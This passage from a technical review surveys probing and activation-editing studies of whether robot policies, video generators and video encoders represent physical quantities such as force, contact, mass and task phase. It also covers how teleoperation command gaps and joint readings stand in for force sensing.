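3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. All 100 copies predict labels for the same new orbits.
5. For each pair of new orbits, the researchers measure how similar the predicted labels are across the copies. They compare the result with that of a reference model that receives the true state.

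Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single answer is correct, and the pattern of answers matters instead. If the network organises orbits by their state, almost every copy should give similar labels to orbits in similar states, and copies should often give different labels to orbits in different states. Neither was true of the orbit network.

An ordinary probe shows whether a quantity can be decoded from a network, but a can's weight, colour and position on the shelf may all be decodable. The inductive bias probe tests which of them the network relies on when it learns something new. Suppose copies of a network learn made-up labels that depend only on a can's weight, from videos in which full cans make the arm sag. A network that groups cans by weight will give a red full can the same label as a blue full can, while one that groups them by colour will give it the same label as a red empty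 can.

The test can also suggest what a network has learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on moves from the board game Othello, and nearly all the moves the networks then predicted were legal. After fine-tuning, however, the networks tended to give different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both, and a network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

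A poor result shows that a network doesn't readily generalise based on the chosen state, but the network may still have the information. The researchers also have to guess the right state in advance.

### Why the orbit network missed the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first. The network therefore had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from these lists, R² was only about 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, and a network can't calculate distances without an accurate map of positions.

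Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. The number of earlier positions the networks received affected what they encoded. With 100 positions, the shape of the ellipse could be decoded almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the networks received only two positions, the force was easier to decode than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 compared with about 0.9.

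The difference arises because, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a·Δt², where a is the acceleration. A network that receives only the last two positions therefore has to work out a. A network that receives 100 positions can use Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method.

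This is weaker evidence of Newtonian physics than it may seem. The sun had the same mass in every orbit and the planet's mass played no role, so the "force" was an acceleration that depended only on the planet's position, and the networks did not have to infer any hidden mass. Linear probes also cannot show whether the networks used the force.

### Video generators

An earlier study, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap between accurate prediction and physical law in video generators. The researchers trained the generators from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. Each generator received the first three frames and produced the rest. For steady motion within the training range, the largest generator's average speed error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that the measuring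 software produced on the original clips. For speeds and sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more clips nor larger networks reliably reduced it.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the video generators imitated the most similar training clip. For example, a generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction.

To find out which features the generator relied on when matching new cases to its training examples, the researchers trained it on red balls and blue squares, then started it with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed to the shape that had been paired with its colour in training. Tests with other pairs of features showed that the generator prioritised colour, then size, velocity and shape. When colour and speed had been paired in training, it changed an object's speed to match its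 colour, even though the first frames showed the real speed. The study could not test mass separately from appearance, because all the balls had the same density and so their size determined their mass.

These were small generators with narrow training data, and later ones produce far more convincing motion. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. But all objects fall with the same acceleration without air resistance, so a realistic fall is not evidence that the generator has inferred the ball's mass. A generator can also learn to match a basketball's appearance to the way basketballs bounce. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

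Newer tests are designed to separate physics from appearance. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) gives a video generator a first frame and a text that specifies a property the frame doesn't show, such as the mass of an object a robot will push. People then judge whether the motion fits the text. *Principia* (2026) has generators, including Veo 3.1, show two events side by side. In one example, a solid and a hollow cylinder of equal mass and radius roll down identical slopes, and the solid one should be faster.

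### Video encoders

A video encoder turns video into activations that a policy can use as input. Meta's V-JEPA is trained on natural videos to predict its own encoding of hidden parts of the video, rather than their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible. An impossible clip might show a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. V-JEPA passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three benchmarks.

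The results were weakest for interactions between objects. A smaller V-JEPA was significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that vanished or stayed up without support, but not at detecting impossible collisions or objects that passed through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low or that such interactions were too rare in the training videos. They also suggest that a system may have to act on objects to learn how they interact.

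Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAEv2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing pixels. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy at recognising impossible clips jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. In simulated clips of a moving ball, probes could decode speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through.

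Fully decoding direction from the encoders took 40 to 50 separate dimensions of the activations at that depth. Shifting the activations along one of these dimensions left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while shifting along all of them brought it within half a degree. A researcher who tested only one dimension could wrongly conclude that the network ignores direction.

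All these quantities describe visible motion. Joseph and colleagues measured acceleration in pixels, without reference to the ball's mass, and note that their tests do not cover contact or force.

### Mass, stiffness and drag

Some evidence suggests that networks can extract hidden physical properties from video. According to *IMPULSE* (2026), the features of V-JEPA 2 and similar models encode elasticity and friction when the motion is visible. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), networks that learned from real videos of objects with measured masses reached 80.1% accuracy, even after the researchers removed the part of the mass that volume predicts. But those networks received mass labels, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone is enough to learn mass.

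Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulation in which a finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Every model received images and the force commanded for the finger, and learned to predict its own later encodings of the scene. Some models also received or predicted readings of touch and of the finger's movement. The table shows the R² of linear probes for each hidden quantity.

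| Extra inputs | Extra predictions | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Touch and finger movement | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Touch and finger movement | Touch and finger movement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Adding touch readings as an input did not help decode stiffness, but training the models to predict them made it decodable, even in a model that received no touch input. The images and commands therefore contained information about stiffness that training on visual prediction alone had not made decodable. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that stiffness strongly affects the peak force of an impact but barely changes where the object goes, so encoding it does little to reduce the training error of a model that predicts only the scene. These models also had the advantage of receiving the commanded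 force, which supplies a scale that most camera-based policies lack.

On recordings from a real robot, training a network without a force target made force harder to decode. The network received images, the arm's pose and force readings. Before training, a linear probe recovered the current force from the network with an R² of 0.91. After the network learned to predict only its own later encodings, R² fell to −0.16, but it stayed at 0.88 when the network also had to predict pose and force. A model that received only images did not encode force in new tasks, even after learning to predict force (R² −0.21). The images were small and grey, so sharper ones might have given a better result.

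### Missing physics or poor extraction?

A probe can fail because the observations lack the information, because training discarded it, or because the network stores it in a form the probe can't decode. Tan and colleagues tested the first possibility by training a separate network to predict the true values from the observations. With touch included, this network recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.78, so missing information doesn't explain the failure of the model that received touch but didn't predict it.

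The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about what a model has learned. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares two predictive models on a task in which an agent pushes a block. A linear probe recovered the block's angle better from the older model, but a small nonlinear probe recovered it better from the newer one. Similarly, VideoMAEv2 scored close to chance when Garrido and colleagues used its prediction error to detect impossible clips, but Joseph and colleagues could recognise such clips by training probes on its largest version.

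Poor extraction can't explain Kang and colleagues' results, because the errors were in the generated videos. It probably doesn't explain the orbit network's results either, since fine-tuning could adjust the whole network and its map of positions was already poor. The poor map is a defect of one design, however, and doesn't show that prediction can never lead to a representation of force.

Testing a model's forecasts avoids some of these problems. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, linear probes recovered drag poorly from the model given all the sensor readings, but the glide distances it forecast decreased with drag at almost exactly the right rate. Another model encoded drag almost perfectly on the same glides but forecast that objects with more drag would travel farther.

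Even the accuracy of a forecast depends on what the output was trained to predict. Tan and colleagues froze one model and trained new output networks to predict the effect of a push. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect, the error was 0.34 for an output trained to predict future encodings and 0.19 for one trained on the effect itself. Supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness barely reduced the error of the output trained on future encodings.

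## What have probes found inside vision-driven robot policies?

A model that predicts video has to output the visible effects of a force. A policy trained by imitation only has to output the demonstrator's next action, so it has even less need to encode force. Probes can test whether it does so anyway. The most detailed evidence concerns contact and comes from MolmoBot, the VLA examined in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

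### Contact in MolmoBot

MolmoBot has a vision-language part and an action part, and only the action part receives joint readings. The action part takes in information from the vision-language part at each of its 36 layers but sends none back. Anything the vision-language part encodes about contact must therefore come from the images taken by the robot's two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist.

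The researchers ran the policy in 299 simulated pick-up episodes and labelled a moment as contact if any part of the gripper touched the object with a force above zero. They trained a linear probe on layer 24 of the vision-language part to predict contact, and tested the probe in houses it had not been trained on. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer.

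The researchers compared the probe with two baselines, one based only on the timing of the task and one based only on how far the gripper had closed. For the forced touches and slips mentioned earlier, they stopped 123 episodes and moved the object while the arm stayed still:

- For an early touch, they chose moments when the policy was commanding an open gripper, and moved the object towards it in steps of 1 centimetre until the two touched.
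- For an induced slip, they chose moments when the gripper was touching the object, usually in a closed grasp, and moved the object away in the same steps until contact ended.

The probe was trained only on ordinary episodes, so its above-chance scores on these tests suggest that it detected more than a closed gripper. A probe that detected only that would have missed the early touches, when the gripper was open, and wrongly reported contact after most of the slips, when it was still closed.

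The researchers also repeated both tests with the gripper forced into the opposite state. Closing it did not make the probe worse at detecting early touches. Opening it before a slip usually released the object at once, which left only 24 usable poses. The probe still gave contact the higher score at 75% of these, but this evidence is weak because, with so few poses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

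These tests make it unlikely that the contact probe relies only on the stage of the task or the state of the gripper. But it might be detecting that the object is very close to the fingers, whether or not they touch. The vision-language part does encode distance. Within 15 centimetres of the object, a linear probe recovers the distance with an error of about 1.3 centimetres. The researchers showed that this distance probe does not simply detect contact, since it is just as accurate when nothing touches the object. The contact probe could still be detecting closeness, however. A stricter test would compare a finger resting on the object with one that stops a millimetre short of it.

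### What the wrist camera shows

The network divides each image into small patches. Probes can decode contact from the activations for the wrist camera's patches starting at the first layer. Contact becomes about as decodable from the activations for the fixed camera's patches and the text only in the middle layers.

Such an early signal suggests a simple visual feature, though the study does not identify it. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the fingers always appear in roughly the same part of the image, and an object fills the space between them only when it is close enough to grip. A change of colour or texture in that space might be enough to predict contact. By layer 24, the signal is spread over the whole image rather than concentrated around the fingers, but earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so its spread is weak evidence of where it came from.

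The feature the probe detects is probably not motion. MolmoBot normally receives the current images and those from eight steps earlier, but right after the researchers moved an object, it received only the current ones. The probe therefore detected the early touches and slips without earlier images that could reveal movement.

If the feature is an object between the fingers, it is a good sign of contact, but contact doesn't cause it, because the object has to be there before the fingers can touch it. A policy that relied on this feature would do well with most objects but fail when a finger hovers just above one, much as the nut-spinning robot did.

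The finding also comes from a single policy in simulation. The researchers repeated several of their other analyses on recordings of real robots, using MolmoBot and two more VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. They left out the contact analysis because the recordings do not contain the true contact states.

### A pause changes the decoded task phase

The same study also found a representation of task phase, which is easier to fool. The researchers divided pick-and-place episodes into four phases: reach, grasp, transport and place. A linear probe on the action part identified the phase with 92% accuracy, averaged over the four phases, compared with 25% for guessing.

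They then gave the policy the current images twice, in place of the current and earlier ones, so that the world appeared to stop. During the reach, this shifted the decoded phase towards "grasp". It also raised the share of steps on which the policy commanded the gripper to close by 43 percentage points during the reach and lowered it by 68 points just before the release, but did not change it during transport.

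The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, in which the arm stops whenever the gripper opens or closes. MolmoBot doesn't receive its own previous actions, so it has to infer the phase of the task from what it sees, and a still arm usually means that the gripper is about to act. If they are right, stillness is a correlate that the policy actually uses. A robot that pauses above a can for some other reason, such as a slow network connection, might close its gripper before reaching the can.

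Without this test, the phase probe would have looked excellent, because its 92% accuracy is about as high as the contact probe's. The phase probe also missed part of the effect, because the researchers had defined the "place" phase to include both lowering the object and letting go of it. Just before the release, the decoded phase usually stayed "place" even though the gripper commands changed more than at any other point.

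### Editing activations

Altering a policy's activations to test whether it uses them can change its actions in the opposite way to what one might expect, as happened in the MolmoBot experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the action part's activations to indicate that the wrist had turned 20 or 40 degrees further than it had. The policy turned the wrist the other way in response, by about a third of a degree for every degree of the edit. When they applied the edit at every step, the wrist ended up turned in the opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit.

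Similarly, if someone holds a warm cloth against a thermostat's sensor, the heating switches off and the room gets colder. The study calls such a representation a "belief", meaning an estimate of the current state that the policy compares with its goal. Editing a belief makes the policy compensate for an error that doesn't exist.

Editing an "action", a representation of the command itself, changes the command directly. The researchers searched for the smallest change to the activations that would reverse the gripper's open or close command without changing the arm's commands. The resulting edits were similar, and a single direction accounted for about 70% of their variation. Moving the activations along that direction reversed the gripper command but also disturbed the arm.

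The two experiments differ in method as well as in the variable edited. The researchers derived the wrist edit from how the activations vary with the wrist's angle, without considering its effect on the commands. They chose the gripper edit because it changed the command, so it was almost certain to work. A similar search would probably also have found edits that turn the wrist in a chosen direction. The contrast is therefore good evidence that altering an estimate can make the policy compensate, but weaker evidence that each variable in a policy is naturally either a belief or an action.

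Contact is decodable in MolmoBot, but the researchers never edited its representation, and nobody has shown that the policy uses it. In the same study, the researchers also tried to reverse the gripper command by editing the vision-language part. By layer 28, these edits worked no better than a control edit, although a probe could still decode the command there. The comparison rests on only 29 edits, but it suggests that information can remain decodable in a layer where altering it no longer affects what the robot does.

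Experimenters would also need to consider which quantity they are testing when they interpret the direction of a response. If a policy compensates, altering its activations to indicate a firmer grip should make it loosen its fingers. But altering them to indicate a heavier can should make it squeeze harder, because it can't change the can's weight.

### From contact to force

The contact probe distinguishes only touching from not touching. A touch of 0.1 newtons and a squeeze of 50 newtons have the same label, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether MolmoBot encodes how hard the gripper presses.

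The simulator computes contact forces, so researchers could train a probe to predict how large they are. But if the simulated objects are rigid, squeezing them harder doesn't change the images, and the vision-language part could only estimate the force from things that correlate with it, such as the kind of object. The action part has joint readings but not the policy's previous commands, so it can't directly compare the commanded position with the actual one, which is how blind robots infer forces.

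Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) use contact force as one of their motivating examples in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They argue that probing for a quantity's current value is not enough, because a robot needs to predict how its next actions will change that value. For example, an object may be at a safe height now but hit the shelf half a second later.

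Let x be the physical state, u a planned sequence of actions, and F_u(x) the resulting state. A quantity ψ, such as the height of a mug, has the future value ψ(F_u(x)). Jeong and colleagues ask whether this value can be written as λ(x)·γ(u), where λ(x) is the list of activations and γ(u) is a list of weights that depends only on the planned actions. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

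The simplest example is a small cart that can drive forwards and turn. Its sideways position after a movement is p + θA + B, where p is its current sideways position, θ is its current heading and A is the distance it drives. B measures how much it turns before driving. If the cart starts straight ahead at p = 0, turns by 0.2 radians and then drives 1 metre, B is 0.2 and it ends up 0.2 metres to the side. If it drives first and then turns, B is zero and its sideways position stays at 0. The activations need to contain only p, θ and the constant 1, and the weights on them are 1, A and B.

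Jeong and colleagues prove that such lists exist for a broad class of systems, to any desired accuracy, as long as the movements are short and gentle enough. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network will have such a list. It also starts from the true physical state, whereas a VLA has only its observations, which may be the same for a full and an empty can. Finally, the proof assumes that the laws of motion vary smoothly with the state, which is false when a finger touches an object, because the contact force begins abruptly.

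Their experiments on a trained policy cover positions and distances but not force. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that plans eight steps at a time, on a simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At each of 404 moments, they tried 32 different action sequences from the same starting point. A probe for the current state recovered the heights of the two mugs with an R² of 0.96 and 0.97. When the same probe was used to forecast the heights after the eight steps, its R² fell to 0.64 and 0.62. Taking the planned actions into account raised these scores to 0.95 and 0.96.

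They then edited the activations in two ways. One edit moved them in the direction where the ordinary probe predicts a higher value of the quantity. The other also accounted for how the policy converts activations into actions. The table shows the median difference in the outcome between the strongest positive and strongest negative edits. A positive number means the quantity changed in the intended direction.

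| Quantity to increase | Ordinary probe direction (mm) | Direction that accounts for the actions (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | −4.2 | +9.8 |
| Height of the white mug | −2.2 | +12.9 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | −2.1 | +11.2 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | −11.3 | +11.9 |
| Closeness of the yellow-and-white mug to its plate | +3.5 | +12.2 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the white mug | 0.0 | +8.9 |
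| Closeness of the gripper to the yellow-and-white mug | +2.9 | +9.3 |

Editing the activations along the ordinary probe's direction moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for the edited state as if it were real, as MolmoBot did with its wrist, but they did not test this. The second kind of edit worked consistently at 138 of 140 moments. This shows that editing the activations can control these quantities, but it does not show that the policy normally controls them using the information that the ordinary probe decodes.

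One can also ask a vision-language model about force in words, although its answer may not reflect what would control a robot. *Exp-Force* (2026), a paper on choosing a grip force before grasping, did this with three models. In one example, a model recognised the object, guessed a friction coefficient of about 0.6 because it had no way to obtain the value from the picture, and applied the formula for rigid objects. Its estimate of 5.5 newtons was too high. Estimates improved substantially when the prompt included relevant examples of earlier grasps.

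### Does the information come from training on robots?

If a probe can decode information from a policy, the policy may have learned it from training on robot actions, or any good image network may encode it. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, although they studied success rather than force.

They collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed runs of simulated tasks, then trained linear probes to predict a value for each frame from the features of various networks. The value was 0 for every frame of a failed run. In a successful run, it rose towards 1 as the end approached, and was about 0.61 at 50 steps before the end. The table shows the probes' R² for new runs of familiar tasks and for new tasks.

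| Source of the features | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Proprioception | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the run | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2 learned from ordinary pictures, and CLIP from pictures with captions. Neither learned to control a robot, but both scored close to the robot policies OpenVLA and π0.5. Even a random projection, which involves no learning, did much better than the joint readings. Most of what the probes found is therefore available from the images without training on actions. Training on actions doesn't always preserve this information, since π0, a predecessor of π0.5, scored only 0.07 on new tasks.

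Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probes' accuracy came only from information about the time step or the task. They paired frames from the same task and time step whose target values differed by at least 0.2, and used the probes to predict which frame had the higher value. Their main probe on π0.5 was correct for 94% of 4,605 pairs, and the average over ten versions of the test was 92%. With the labels randomly swapped, accuracy was about 50%.

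This rules out elapsed time and task identity as explanations, but not visible progress. After 100 steps, one robot may have pushed the plate almost into place while another hasn't touched it, and a single image would show which is closer to success. A similar test for force would also have to match the object, its position and the stage of the task.

The probes often failed on new tasks in other benchmarks. On RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks, R² for π0.5 fell from above 0.8 on familiar tasks to below −0.7 on new ones. A force probe that worked only on familiar objects could be using each object's identity to predict the force that usually goes with it.

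Zhang and colleagues used the success probe to choose between 16 action sequences proposed by π0.5. On a plate-pushing task, this succeeded 44.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a random choice and 26.7% for the policy's usual method. But the selection procedure also ran each sequence in the simulator and factored in its reward and any immediate success, so we can't attribute the gain to the probe alone. The result also doesn't show that π0.5 itself uses the information the probe detects, because an external program made the choice.

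Probes can also help predict when a policy will fail. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tested several signals from π0.5. The best predictor was the confidence of a probe for movement direction. Probes for the gripper's state, the signal most closely related to contact, were weaker predictors.

### Do policies use earlier images?

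Forces are often visible only through change, as when a can slips, an arm sags or a heavy box rises slowly. A VLA that receives earlier images could use such changes, but experiments on three VLAs from two architecture families suggest that these policies make little use of them. Linear probes could decode the content of past images throughout the networks, but almost all of what they decoded was also in the current image. The past images affected the actions only when the current image was heavily degraded.

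When successive images look nearly alike, a high score for decoding a past image is weak evidence that the policy encodes what changed between them. If a can slips 3 millimetres between two images, both show a can between two fingers, and only the 3-millimetre shift is evidence of a weak grip. Imitation training does little to make a policy encode that shift if the current image is nearly always enough to predict the demonstrator's next action.

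MolmoBot's response to the frozen images shows that a VLA's actions can depend on how the current image differs from earlier ones. But the difference there was whether the whole arm appeared to be moving, which is much easier to see than a slip of a few millimetres. A direct test of slip detection would pair the same current image with two different earlier images, one with the can higher between the fingers and one with it in the same position, and check whether the policy tightens its grip only in the first case.

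## Which signals can a policy use in place of force?

Policies that make little use of small visual changes can still press buttons, wipe boards and push plugs into sockets without a force sensor. They often use joint readings, how wide the gripper is open, or the way the demonstrations recorded the operator's commands. Some of these signals are physical cues to force, while others only correlate with it.

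### Commands that the robot cannot reach

Many demonstrations come from leader-follower teleoperation, in which the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand and a "follower" arm copies its joint positions to do the task. Suppose the operator pushes the leader 10 millimetres past the point where the follower's eraser meets a whiteboard. The board stops the follower, but the follower's springlike controller keeps pushing towards the commanded position. At a stiffness of 1,500 N/m, the arm presses with 15 newtons.

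ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two such pairs of arms, depends on this effect. Its policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), receives camera images and the follower's joint positions, and predicts a short sequence, or chunk, of the leader's positions. According to *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), the policy must learn the leader's positions because the difference between the leader's and follower's positions implicitly defines the force. A policy that learned the follower's positions instead would move the eraser to the board but hardly press on it.

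The board's resistance causes the gap between the arms, so the gap is a physical cue. But ACT gets this cue only through the actions it learns to imitate. When ACT controls the robot, it receives the follower's position but not its own earlier commands, so it can produce a force without measuring it. If the board is 5 millimetres further away than usual and ACT still aims for the same point, the eraser presses with 7.5 newtons instead of 15.

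### Removing the gap from ACT

Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026), in *Beyond Implicit Force*, tested how much ACT depends on this gap. They trained four versions on a robot with one leader and one follower. Two versions predicted the leader's positions, as usual, and two predicted the follower's, which removes the gap. One version of each kind also received joint torques estimated from the motor currents. The robot had three cameras and four tasks:

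- **Wiping:** it had to press an eraser against a board while moving sideways.
- **Plug insertion:** it had to straighten a tilted plug and push it into a power strip, with a second attempt if the first touched the plug but failed.
- **Bottle pressing:** it had to squash a soft bottle if the bottle was vented, but back away if it was locked and therefore stiff. The two states looked alike.
- **Foam stopping:** it had to stop on light contact with a featureless black block of foam, which came in three heights.

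The table shows success rates for the first three tasks. Each version had 20 trials for wiping and 10 for each of the other columns.

| Predicted positions | Torque readings | Wiping | Plug insertion | Vented bottle | Locked bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | No | 60% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Leader | Yes | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Follower | No | 15% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Follower | Yes | 95% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

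When the policy had neither the gap nor torque readings, the eraser tended to hover over the board. Wong and colleagues conclude that ACT's success at contact tasks depends heavily on the gap. This apparent force-awareness was limited in the bottle test, where ordinary ACT succeeded with every vented bottle and no locked one, so it could push hard enough but did not respond to resistance. Only the versions with torque readings handled both.

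Part of the collapse may be unrelated to force. The version without the gap or torque readings sometimes hesitated or never started the task. A follower lags behind its leader even in free movement, so its recorded positions may be too close together to keep the arm moving when a policy uses them as commands. The version with torque readings but no gap wiped successfully in 95% of trials, so a policy can also produce pressure without the leader's positions. That version may have learned to keep moving down until the torque matched the demonstrations, but the study didn't test this.

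In the foam task, all four versions stopped at about the right height, including the one with neither signal. The cameras, one of which viewed the foam from the side, may have been enough for that, so stopping on contact is weak evidence that a policy senses contact. The versions with torque readings came closer to the demonstrators' final force.

### Using the gap as an input

A policy that receives both the commanded and the actual positions can also use the gap between them to sense resistance. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such policies for a low-cost pair of arms. They first pressed an arm slowly against a digital scale and compared the gap with the measured force. The relation was nearly linear in every direction (R² above 0.95), but its slope depended on the arm's pose.

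| Direction | Stiffness with the arm drawn in (N/m) | Stiffness with the arm extended (N/m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 3,501 | 2,914 | −17% |
| Sideways | 791 | 314 | −60% |
| Vertical | 1,709 | 328 | −81% |

Leverage explains much of the change. If a single joint resists turning with stiffness K, the end of an arm of length r behaves like a spring with stiffness K/r², so doubling the length cuts the stiffness to a quarter. An arm with six joints is more complicated, but the same principle applies.

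A fixed conversion from gap to force can therefore be badly wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to wipe ink off a microwave that wasn't fastened down. Removing the ink took more than 10 newtons, but 25 would push the microwave away. Suppose a robot should press downwards with 15 newtons. With the arm drawn in, that takes a gap of 15/1,709 metres, or 8.8 millimetres. With the arm extended, the same gap produces only 328 × 0.0088 = 2.9 newtons, too little to remove the ink, but the fixed conversion still gives 15. If the extended arm did press with 15 newtons, the gap would be 46 millimetres and the conversion would give 78.

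The high R² does not rule out this error, because it measures how well a line fits within one pose. A policy that also receives the joint positions can learn how the slope changes with pose, but only if its demonstrations cover enough poses.

Xu and colleagues then compared three ways of training π0. One version predicted the follower's positions and another predicted the leader's commands. The third also predicted the leader's commands, but it received past commands as input, so it could compare them with the arm's actual positions. None received force, touch or motor-current readings.

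| Task | Predicts positions | Predicts commands | Predicts commands and receives past ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a stiff microwave button | 0/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a plug, holes visible | 0/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Insert a plug, holes hidden | 0/20 | 8/20 | 16/20 |
| Wipe off all the ink | 1/20 | 4/20 | 18/20 |

Learning the commands was nearly enough for the button and the visible socket, where the robot mainly had to push or grip firmly, but not for tasks where it had to adjust to what it encountered. When the socket's holes were hidden, the policy without past commands often pushed hard while the pins were still against the faceplate. In the wiping task, it often moved sideways before it was pressing hard enough.

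In another test from the same paper, the robot picked identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams off a conveyor belt and had to sort them by weight. The policies used Diffusion Policy, a method that generates actions by gradually refining random noise. The version that predicted positions sorted 17 of 33 objects correctly and the version that predicted commands sorted 20 of 36, both close to guessing. The version that also received past commands sorted 41 of 46, because the heavy objects made the arm lag further behind its commands during the lift.

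The operators knew each object's weight in advance, which often leads to demonstrations that a policy can't reproduce. It did no harm here because the task required lifting the object before making the choice, and the lift revealed the weight. During the test, the policy issued the commands itself, so it could not have relied on the operators' knowledge.

### The gripper's opening

The gripper's joint readings can also reveal an object's width and, together with the command, the grip force. But many policies receive only a single value for "open" or "closed", which is the same whether the gripper holds a can or nothing, and may just repeat the last command.

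Yang and colleagues call this gripper state ambiguity. In their demonstrations, a closed gripper almost always held something, because the operators made sure of the grasp before continuing. To break that link, the researchers forced the gripper shut too early in half of their trials on a real robot. After this disturbance, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 0% of ten trials at lifting an object, 0% of ten at opening a drawer and 20% of ten at opening an oven. RDT-1B, a VLA, succeeded in 10%, 30% and 30% on the same tasks. The policies often pulled or lifted with nothing in the gripper.

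Both policies received the exact angle of the gripper's joint, which differs between a full and an empty grasp, so they had the necessary information. But the demonstrations did little to teach them what a completely closed gripper means.

Yang and colleagues solved the problem with a hand-written rule rather than more learning. If the fingers close all the way, the controller reopens them, so closed fingers again mean that something is between them. With this rule, a policy trained in simulation succeeded in 80%, 80% and 90% of the disturbed trials. It had 2,000 demonstrations per task, while the other policies had 50 to 60, so a comparison with equal data is more informative. On the oven task, a policy trained on the same simulated demonstrations succeeded after a disturbance 10% of the time without the rule and 90% with it.

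They also added empty grasps to the simulated demonstrations without using the rule. Diffusion Policy then always reopened the gripper after a disturbance, but it never opened the oven. Even when it had grasped the handle, it kept opening and closing the fingers, apparently because it couldn't detect from images whether it was holding anything. Differences between simulated and real images probably contributed.

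Joint and gripper readings can outweigh clear visual evidence in a policy's decisions. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed the gripper early while π0 was picking up a cup. In 46 of 50 trials, the policy carried on to the goal without the cup. When they replaced the joint and gripper readings with zeros, it carried on without the cup in only 17 trials and went back for it in the other 33. But zeroing the readings also lowered the success rate in normal trials from 70% to 40%, so the policy depended on them for ordinary work too.

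### When joint readings make a policy worse

Joint readings can even lower a policy's success when nobody disturbs the gripper. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared policies that received only images with policies that also received the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The image-only policies did better on all eight simulated tasks and all six real ones. In simulation, they picked an object out of a bin in 63% of attempts, compared with 49% for the policies with both inputs. When the objects started in positions outside the training range, the success rates were 59% and 32%.

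Lu and colleagues tested when the extra readings did harm. They let an image-only policy perform an assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of the policy that had both inputs. This made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly lowered success when the movement had to change, for instance when the robot had to locate the base for a part. At those moments the right action depends on where the object is, which can't be determined from the gripper's own position.

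Their explanation is that training favours whichever input reduces the error fastest. As a gripper closes, the image changes by a few pixels, while the reading of its opening changes directly. The network learns to rely on the reading, and the part that processes images then gets too little training.

The remedy is to estimate the probability ρ that the movement is about to change, then scale each training update to the part of the policy that processes joint readings by 1 − ρ, up to a constant factor. If ρ is 0.9, that part learns at a tenth of its usual rate. Policies trained this way outperformed the image-only ones on all 14 tasks, and scored 70% on the bin task. Joint readings therefore contain useful information, and the harm comes from how training uses them.

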